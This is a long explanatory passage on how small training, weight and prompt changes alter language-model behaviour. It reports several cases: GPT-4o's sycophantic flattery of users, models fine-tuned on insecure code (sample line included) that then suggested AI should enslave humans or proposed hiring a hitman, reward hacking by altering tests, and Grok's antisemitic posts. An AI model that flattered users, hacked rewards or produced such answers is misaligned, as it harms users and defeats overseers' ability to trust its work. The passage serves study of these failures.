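Attention heads are fairly large parts of a network, and researchers often want finer detail, such as which concepts the network represents. They can't easily read this from individual neurons, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to separate them. It learns a long list of features and rebuilds the original network's activity at each moment from a few of them. One feature might be active at percentage signs and another at words such as "often" and "sometimes".

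Some researchers hoped that this would produce a complete list of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether a single such list exists. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of the same Pythia model. The autoencoders saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the seed for their starting weights.

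The features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means two features point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner and a similarity of at least 0.7 on both of two separate measures. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder, with 131,000 features, on the 8-billion-weight model Llama 3, 30% were shared.

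Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one of them. After nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others. Many of these were not obvious errors. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description predicted fairly well when it would be active. Its closest match in another autoencoder responded to letters inside longer words.

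The amount of overlap depends heavily on the autoencoder's design. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older type, and earlier studies with smaller autoencoders of that type had reported over 90%. Longer training also increased the overlap, while a longer list of features reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that such a list is a useful way to divide up a model's activity but not a complete inventory of what the model uses.

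This experiment used the same language model throughout, so it does not show that two training runs of a language model learn different features. It does show that comparing two models through their autoencoders could easily mislead. If researchers trained one autoencoder on each of two models and found that 42% of the features matched, the models might differ greatly or might be identical. To interpret that figure, the researchers would first need to know how well two autoencoders trained on a single model agree.

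### The level at which methods repeat

Similar networks are most likely to share the general steps of a calculation, at least for simple tasks such as adding numbers or choosing a name. They are much less likely to share the parts that carry out those steps, such as particular heads or frequencies, and their individual weights generally don't match at all. But a description that fits more networks also gives less detail about each one. Knowing that a network combines several circles is enough to explain how it can add correctly. To predict which sums it will get wrong after losing a circle, a researcher also needs to know how the numbers are arranged on the remaining circles and whether the scores depend on a − b.

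A circuit found in one model is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about other models. Researchers can use it to decide what kinds of parts to look for, but they have to locate those parts again in each new model and test whether the model depends on them. Sometimes they have to do this even for a later checkpoint of the same model.

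## Which small changes to a training recipe change how a model behaves?

A new seed, or one changed bit in one weight, usually produces a model that answers some questions differently but scores about the same overall. Other equally short edits change the character of almost everything a model writes. An edit's effect depends mostly on how many training updates it affects and whether it pushes them all in the same direction.

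Training adds up a long series of small updates. In plain gradient descent,

```
final weights = starting weights − step size × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)
```

where g₁ is the gradient at the first update and gₙ the gradient at the last. Suppose an edit adds an extra push of size s to every update. Pushes in the same direction add up to n × s, while pushes in random directions mostly cancel and typically leave a total of about √n × s. Over 10,000 updates, that is 10,000s compared with 100s. This is only a rough guide, because even one altered update affects all the later ones. But nothing steers those later changes towards any particular behaviour.

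An edit can greatly change a model's behaviour if it alters every update in a consistent way, and its length matters little. Adding a minus sign to the reward formula alters every update, while adding 1,000 lines of code to log training progress can leave them all unchanged. Similarly, adding the same sentence to the start of every training example affects every gradient, while deleting one document from a dataset of trillions of words hardly changes the sum of the updates.

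### A sign error at OpenAI

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an accident of this kind at OpenAI. The researchers wanted GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights, to continue book excerpts in a cheerful way. Paid workers read four continuations at a time and chose the most positive and happy one. The researchers used these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give any continuation a score, r. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-2 to write continuations with high scores.

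Maximising the score alone doesn't work. When the researchers tried it with an automatic measure of cheerfulness, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They therefore subtracted a penalty for departing from ordinary text. If the original model gives a continuation y the probability ρ(y), and the model in training gives it π(y), then

```
reward = r(y) − β × log( π(y) / ρ(y) )
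```

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, or KL, which measures how far the model differs from the original. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Training used 2 million continuations in batches of 1,024, with four updates per batch, so this one formula affected about 7,800 updates.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of r. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the model learned to write unpleasant text in natural language. Three versions of the objective help to make sense of this:

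```
 r − βKL    as intended: cheerful, ordinary prose
−r + βKL    both signs reversed: gibberish
−r − βKL    fluent text of the worst-rated kind
```

Ziegler and colleagues describe the bug only in words, so the third formula is an inference from the result they report. Reversing both signs of the intended formula gives the second line, which would reward the model for moving away from ordinary text. Given the reported result, the KL term must still have acted as a penalty. The bug may have reversed the whole reward and then reversed the KL term a second time.

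The arithmetic shows why the second and third lines differ so much. For the intended objective, the best possible model gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y) × e^(r/β). For the third formula, the exponent changes to −r/β. Here is the effect with invented scores and β = 0.5:

```
continuation   original   score r   r − βKL   −r − βKL
cheerful        30.0%       +2       95.9%      0.1%
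neutral         69.9%        0        4.1%     19.0%
explicit         0.1%       −4        0.0%     80.9%
```

A kind of text that the original model wrote once in a thousand times now makes up four-fifths of the output. Gibberish stays rare because its original probability is so close to zero that no realistic score can offset it. Under the second formula, gibberish easily earns the highest reward. Suppose the model always writes one gibberish string of 24 tokens, the length used in training, and the original model gave each token a probability of 1 in 50,000. The logarithm is then about 260, which adds 130 to the reward, while the scores differ by only a few points.

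The explicit row is there because the workers were instructed to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. Such text therefore had the lowest scores, and the faulty model soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt it had to continue was innocent.

Anyone who read and understood the faulty lines could have predicted fluent text with low scores. In this respect the bug resembles the change from plus to minus in the earlier function f, which was sensitive but not opaque. To predict that the text would be sexually explicit, a reader would also have needed the instructions given to the workers, which are not in the code. Nobody caught the error in time because the researchers were asleep while the model trained. An automatic check for fluent English would not have caught it. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any worker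 stop a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

What the instructions left out may also have mattered. In the same project, the researchers trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They told workers to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. The models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some workers may have treated it as a quick sign of accuracy. For Reddit posts, workers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. A sentence about copying would have influenced up to 60,000 human judgements and, through them, every update to the models. But the researchers did not repeat the experiment with different instructions, so it is unknown how much that sentence would have changed the models' behaviour.

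### Details that nobody thinks of as design

Some lines of code that strongly affect a model's behaviour look routine, whereas a flipped sign is plainly an error. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a later OpenAI project that used the same method to train models to summarise Reddit posts. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, they describe training models of three sizes, from 1 billion to 6.9 billion weights, and list more than 20 details that someone repeating the work would need to get right.

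One detail concerns a shortcut that many programmers use:

```
tokenizer.pad_token_id = tokenizer.eos_token_id
```

The texts in a training batch must all have the same length, so the program fills up the shorter ones with a padding token. One line of code can reuse the token that marks the end of a text as padding, which avoids creating a separate token. But the training code leaves padding out of the loss, so it then leaves out the real end markers too. As a result, the model isn't trained to stop and, according to Huang and colleagues, will often keep writing after a summary should have ended.

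The end marker also matters during reinforcement learning. The reward model produces a score at every token, but its training used only the score at the end marker, so the other scores are meaningless. In one example, the end marker scored 0.65 and the first token scored −4.87. A summary without an end marker therefore has no valid score. Giving every such summary a fixed reward of −1 solves this problem and also discourages the model from rambling.

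Another detail is dropout, which is commonly used to switch off randomly chosen units during training. The reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, divides the probability the model now gives a response by the probability it gave when it generated the response. Before the first update, this ratio should be exactly 1. With dropout on, different units are switched off in the two calculations, so the ratio is wrong from the start and the KL penalty is also unreliable. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off.

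The case for these precautions rests mainly on how the code works, but Huang and colleagues tested one optional step, reward whitening, by comparing models trained with and without it. Whitening here means rescaling the rewards in each batch so that their standard deviation becomes 1 while their average stays the same. The models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5, which acted as judge, preferred those summaries less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two kinds of model did about equally well. Whether whitening makes a model worse therefore depends on whether one wants longer summaries.

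Other details hardly matter. Moving the padding from the right to the left changed the largest reward model's average score by about 0.0005.

An experienced engineer could have foreseen the problem with the padding token, but only by knowing that another part of the program skips padding, which the line itself doesn't show. The effect of whitening on length is much harder to foresee from the code, and it took an experiment to find it.

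Someone who understood every line of the code could have warned that a model might exploit flaws in the reward model, but could not have predicted in which runs this would happen. Huang and colleagues trained each model size with four random seeds. In two of the runs with the smallest model, the KL reached about 50 in one and 85 in the other. These runs earned higher rewards than the others, even after the penalty, but some of their summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best of the largest models.

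### Several harmless changes at once

In commercial training, the reward usually combines several signals, and a developer can change the balance between them without making any error. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

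OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

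A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. Now suppose two separate proposals would each shift 20% of the total weight from the primary signal to signals of the second kind:

```
weights (primary / ratings)   honest   flattering
1.0 / 0.0                      1.00       0.80
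0.8 / 0.2  (one proposal)      0.90       0.82
0.6 / 0.4  (both)              0.80       0.84
```

Training still favours honesty with either proposal alone, but with both it favours flattery in every update that compares such replies. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights. It also calls its explanation an early assessment, which includes no experiment that removed one change at a time.

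OpenAI's tests before the release did not reveal the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The user test may have had the same flaw as the new reward, since both counted a pleased user as a success.

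People inside OpenAI could have foreseen that any shift would be towards sycophancy, because users often favour agreeable replies and the company had already discussed this risk in GPT-4o. To foresee that the shift would happen, they would have needed to train the combined version and test it for sycophancy. Outsiders could not see the changed lines. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

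### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

The training examples can have as much leverage as the reward, particularly in fine-tuning, where a small dataset may supply every update. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Each answer contained a security flaw and no comment about it. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file. The answer copies the file and then adds this line, which lets every user of the computer change it:

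```
os.chmod(destination, 0o777)
```

After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, as expected. Betley and colleagues also asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used a separate copy of GPT-4o to rate each answer for harm and coherence, and discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model unexpectedly gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful ones that its developers would not want, 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband consider hiring a hitman. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

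They then tested which feature of the data was responsible. Models did not become misaligned in this way when fine-tuned on secure code, or when fine-tuned on the same insecure code with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance because the user was teaching a class about security. The answers in the two insecure-code datasets were the same, so someone who read only the answers could not have told which dataset would cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, since giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user looks malicious, but giving it to a teacher who asked for it is helpful.

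In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on 14,927 number sequences that GPT-4o had produced when told to be "evil and misaligned". They removed this instruction from the training data. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Models trained on them also became misaligned, most clearly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Sequences produced without the instruction had almost no such effect.

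A few bad examples in a large dataset would probably not be enough to make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues cite an OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which mixed insecure code with harmless examples and found that at least 75% of the data had to be insecure to cause misalignment. The harmless examples may push the weights the other way. The study also found that further training on a small amount of harmless data could reverse the misalignment.

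Reading the changed lines would hardly have helped anyone predict these results, since the fine-tuning code was the same for secure and insecure data. Someone who read the insecure data would have predicted that the model would write insecure code, and Betley and colleagues write that their first findings surprised even researchers in the field.

### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Other researchers have reproduced the effect many times, but its size depends on choices that seem incidental. Betley and colleagues found it mainly in more capable models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets. Susceptibility varied widely, with no clear relationship to model size. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 model families, insecure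 code produced the effect only in versions specialised for programming. A result from GPT-4o therefore doesn't show what the same 6,000 examples would do to another model.

A single rate of misaligned answers can also be misleading. It depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned, and it may not separate a loss of ability from a change in behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models with similar rates can behave quite differently, and that particular behaviours can shift a lot even when the rate is low. Deception rose most consistently. The paper's uncertainty estimates do not cover all the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs, so some of the differences between models may come from the random seed.

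*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows that an irrelevant property of the training data can produce a striking result. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, first on risky financial advice and then on sound advice. The risky advice made the model misaligned, but 40 examples of sound advice almost eliminated the misalignment. A second round of risky advice did not bring it back, as if the model had become immune. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They used one model and eight test questions, which is enough to cast doubt on the apparent immunity but not to establish how models in general recover.

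The format of the training data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote training examples in a different format while keeping their content, for example by turning bad medical advice into short functions that return the same advice. This lowered the rate of misaligned answers for every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues had found that models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in the form of code. A test that asks questions only in ordinary prose can therefore underestimate misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can leave misalignment in place but hidden until something in the context triggers it.

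#### Why does the harm spread?

Researchers disagree about the cause. The OpenAI study attributes the effect to "misaligned persona" features, patterns of internal activity that represent a certain kind of character. Training data includes many stories about villains, so fine-tuning may more easily strengthen a villainous persona the model already represents than teach it to write bad code without changing its other behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports this with evidence from four open-weight models, in which fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villainous characters and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing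 Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise argues that the relevant features exist before any harmful fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model simply switches to an evil persona, because fine-tuned models behave differently from models told to be evil. A fine-tuned model is most harmful on questions that resemble its training data, and they found no such pattern in a model with an evil prompt. They also compared the internal changes that different datasets cause. Training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice changed one model in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.77 out of a possible 1. For bad medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04, or practically none.

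This is good evidence against the idea that every harmful dataset activates the same villainous persona. It is weaker evidence against personas in general, because a model could have learned many unpleasant characters, and different datasets could strengthen different ones. Either way, the outcome depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning, and neither the new examples nor the fine-tuning code contains that information. Li and colleagues argue that someone with access to the original model can forecast where the harm will spread.

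### One sentence in the training prompt

In Betley's experiment with teachers, the wording of the request decided whether bad examples had a bad influence. The same can happen in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own bad examples. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a program might alter the tests so that the broken program passes. If the scoring program doesn't detect this, the reward makes such tricks more common.

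In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learn to hack their rewards can become misaligned in other ways, and that the way hacking was described during training changed how far the misconduct spread. In a similar experiment described in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose clearly when a model began to hack its rewards, but not in runs that never learned to hack. Some models were trained with prompts that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour, a method called inoculation prompting. These models also learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never hacked.

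Such a sentence can have a large effect because the model reads it before every attempt, so it affects every update. It can do this even if the reward stays the same and the hacking continues. The explanation that Betley and colleagues propose for insecure code plausibly applies here too. Without the sentence, each rewarded trick is an example of cheating, so training strengthens whatever else the model associates with cheaters. The sentence makes the same trick an example of doing what the prompt allows.

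*Shallow Beliefs* reports that training a model beforehand on artificial documents meant to convince it that reward hacking is acceptable did not give the same protection. The trained model expressed this belief far more often than the original did, even under hostile questioning and in debate, and it described its own reward hacking more favourably. But when it then learned to hack, the misalignment still spread.

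Someone comparing only the two training prompts would have had little reason to expect such a large effect, and might well have guessed that permission to cheat would make the model worse. A researcher who knew the results for insecure code could have predicted that the sentence giving permission would help. The same reasoning would have led them to expect the documents to protect the model too, and questioning the model about its beliefs would have made them more confident.

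## What can a small edit to a finished model do?

After training, people can still alter an AI system by editing its weights, the code that runs it or its system prompt, though a changed weight can no longer affect later training updates. Developers routinely round or delete a large share of a model's weights with little effect, but setting one particular weight to zero can leave a model unable to write a sentence.

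### One weight among billions

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, a language model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. The model then wrote gibberish. In a separate test, they left that weight alone and zeroed the 7,000 largest others, some of them larger than it:

```
                         average accuracy    perplexity
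original model                70.1%               5.67
one weight removed            35.1%           1,211
7,000 others removed          69.2%               6.08
```

The accuracy is an average over seven tests. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss. A perplexity of 5.67 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 1 in 5.67. Removing one weight lowered that probability to about 1 in 1,200.

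Yu and colleagues call such a weight a super weight. They found at most six in any model, mostly in early layers. They explain a super weight's effect using the weighted sums in each layer. Changing a weight by Δw changes the sum by Δw × x, where x is that weight's input, so even a large weight hardly matters if its input is always close to zero. A super weight has an exceptionally large input, and the product of the two is much larger than the rest of the sum. Skip connections, which pass a layer's values on unchanged to later layers, then carry this huge value through the rest of the network. The value has the same size and position whatever the prompt.

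The super weight also makes very common words less likely. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the huge value by hand, average accuracy rose from 35% to 50%, recovering about 42% of the loss. The weight must therefore also affect the model in ways other than through the huge value.

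#### Do all models have one?

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and the perplexity of all five rose enormously. Zeroing Mistral-7B's only super weight reduced its accuracy on four-option science questions from 80.3% to 25.6%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

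In five other models, they zeroed the largest weights instead, and nothing measurable changed. This doesn't establish their conclusion that some language models lack this weakness. They did not search these models for the spikes in activity that Yu and colleagues use to find super weights, and the 7,000 weights in Llama-7B had already shown that size is a poor guide to importance. For the same reason, *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) is weak evidence that super weights are universal. It reports isolated, unusually large weights in all eight models it examined in enough detail, but these are not necessarily super weights.

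Wesel (2025) ran a better test on four mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few specialised subnetworks for each token, and reported it in a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*. Wesel searched for spikes in activity and zeroed the weights responsible. Only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text, after losing three weights. Wesel suspects that spreading the work over many subnetworks usually keeps any one weight from becoming essential, but has not tested this.

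The damage can look different between tests. In Subramanian's experiment, removing OLMo-7B's super weights raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024 but lowered its accuracy on the science questions only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In that test, the model only has to rank four ready-made answers, so it may still put the right answer first even if it can't write a sentence.

A super weight's function matters more than its exact value. *Superweight Surgery* describes removing a super weight from OLMo-1B and then training a small patch to a single row of weights. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance without recreating the original weight.

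### Rounding and deleting weights in bulk

To make models cheaper to run, developers delete many weights at once (pruning) or store them with fewer digits (quantisation). Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers removed 30% to 50% of the weights without retraining or a collapse in performance. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) found that two pruning methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, kept perplexity close to the original for most models. But Falcon 7B's perplexity rose from 19.93 to 85.68 with Wanda.

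These methods work largely because they delete weights selectively. Wanda scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights, for which Δw × x is small. Rounding alters nearly every weight, but each error is small, and errors in random directions mostly cancel.

A single large weight can still make rounding much less accurate for the other weights in its block. Suppose the weights in a block lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and each must be rounded to one of 16 evenly spaced values, about 0.013 apart. If the block also contains a weight of 2.0, the 16 values must cover the range from −0.1 to 2.0. They are then 0.14 apart, so every ordinary weight is rounded to either −0.1 or 0.04. Yu and colleagues avoid this by setting the super weight aside, limiting the other extreme weights, rounding, and then putting the super weight back. This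 let them use simple rounding on much larger blocks than before.

### How other people's requests change an answer

The code that runs a model chooses a token at each step. At a setting called temperature zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. This involves no random draw, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time.

A model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which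 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The differences came from the number of requests the server was handling. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the processor divides up its sums, and so how it rounds them. The order in which small processors finish can alter sums during training, but Thinking Machines Lab found that it has no effect when a finished model runs, since repeating the same calculation with the same batch gives the same result to the last bit. After the researchers rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical. The rewritten operations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model.

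A bigger change in batch size doesn't necessarily have a bigger effect. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the reply to one prompt changed from token 58 onwards when the prompt ran in a batch of eight instead of alone. In batches of 32 and 128, the reply was the same as when the prompt ran alone.

#### When a rounding error matters

Rounding affects the choice of token only if the two highest scores are very close. More exactly, the token changes when

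```
error in runner-up's score − error in leader's score  >  leader's lead
```

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running the same models on the same hardware in two 16-bit number formats, which round differently. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and task. Rounding errors built up in every run, whether or not the text changed. For one small model, the top-scoring token's median lead over the runner-up was about 0.00001 where the outputs split, compared with 5.9 in prompts whose outputs agreed. Recalculating the final scores more precisely at near-ties, about 1% of all steps, raised the share of replies that matched exactly by up to 36 percentage points. This stopped working in batches of eight or more, so errors from earlier in the network must sometimes matter too.

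### Why text generation amplifies small differences

Choosing the highest score works like a branch in an ordinary program. A rounding error has no effect on the choice if the top score has a wide lead, but it can change which word is chosen if the lead is tiny. That word then becomes part of the input for every later step, so the model continues a different text. Even if all later arithmetic were exact, the two replies would not converge again.

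*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model's two most likely next words were "know" and "have". "Know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

Longer replies contain more near-ties. If each token has a chance q of changing, the chance that at least one of n tokens changes is

```
1 − (1 − q)ⁿ
```

If q were 0.1% (an invented figure), this would be 1% for a reply of ten tokens, 63% for 1,000 tokens and almost 100% for 10,000.

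Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, should therefore vary most. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, and the length of its replies typically varied by about 9,200 tokens. For an ordinary model of similar size, the figures were 1.71 points and 211 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic, both models gave the same results on every combination.

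The 9-point figure amounts to only about three problems, because AIME'24 has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each. On a set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points. As with Jordan's image classifiers, much of the variation in individual answers cancels out in the average.

#### Wording or substance?

Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City, so both versions of that sentence are true. Programs can also differ in wording and still do the same thing. When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write programs in both number formats, only 26.2% of the pairs were identical, but 97.6% had the same test result.

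On school mathematics problems, the same model's answer switched between right and wrong in 19% of cases. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same models and instructions on different tasks. At most 1.5% of answers switched when the model only had to classify a short question, compared with up to 9.8% on school mathematics. Overall accuracy on the mathematics stayed between 61.0% and 64.3%.

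A classification takes only a few tokens, so there are few chances for a near-tie between candidate tokens. A mathematical solution is longer, and each line depends on the ones before, so a different word early on can lead to a different method or a mistake. An accuracy of around 62% also suggests that many of the problems are near the limit of what the model can do. The model may solve such a problem with one approach and fail with another, whereas almost any approach will solve an easy problem.

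If the model is controlling an agent, a changed token may also begin a different command. If that command deletes a file, rewording a later sentence won't restore it.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Differences in rounding have no consistent direction, so they rarely make a model worse on average, but faults in the code around a model can. Between August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had deteriorated. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models, not in the models' weights.

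One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed requests among its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

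A wrong setting on another group of servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked questions in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some programs the model wrote had obvious errors.

The remaining fault surfaced when engineers fixed an older one. The code that runs Claude picks each token from only the most probable candidates. In December 2024, engineers noticed that it sometimes dropped the most probable token, because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, and these steps ranked different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch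 sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared could also depend on whether debugging tools were switched on.

That last edit would have looked like a sensible correction to anyone who read it, because the bug was in the compiler. Anthropic's evaluations also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A wrong token becomes part of the input for later steps, where the model can sometimes correct it.

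A later fault was easier to find in the code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an edit of March 2026 that was meant to delete most of the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, it did so at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights had not changed. The edit had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. When Anthropic later gave the edit and the surrounding code to two models, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

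### Single lines in a system prompt

A system prompt is part of the input at every step of every reply, so one line in it can push all of a model's replies in the same direction. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a code update on 7 July had accidentally added outdated instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours.

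xAI looked for the instructions responsible by running ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. The programmer Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines xAI identified. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending politically correct people. Another told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. The third told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and some of those posts on X were extremist.

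xAI also stated that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in words that The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* reproduces. That can't be entirely right. The ablations may show that Grok would have behaved better without the lines, but how a model responds to a line depends on its weights, and another model might only have become ruder. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* points out that xAI discloses little about Grok's training data, so outsiders cannot judge how much the training contributed.

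Within days, xAI also used prompt lines to correct a newer model, Grok 4, which had been giving its surname as Hitler. They told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity (Willison, 2025).

Anthropic has measured the effect of a line that looked much more harmless. In April 2026, to make Claude Opus 4.7 less wordy, it added a line to Claude Code's prompt that set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one of these, the line lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic withdrew it four days after release.

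Singling out the one evaluation that got worse tends to exaggerate an effect, although seeing the drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. The figure is also specific to one prompt, because Anthropic says the line caused the harm in combination with other wording changes. Shorter replies were easier to predict from the line than worse programs were. However, the text a model writes between tool calls becomes input for its next steps, so limiting that text may also limit how much of its working the model can use.

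## What can be predicted about a model before it is trained?

Developers can forecast a language model's average loss on new text fairly accurately before they train it, if they know how many weights it will have and how much text it will read. They use a scaling law, which is a formula fitted to the results of many smaller training runs. The best-known one, published by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, is

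```
L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β
```

L is the loss, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from too few weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from too little text. A and B set the size of these terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

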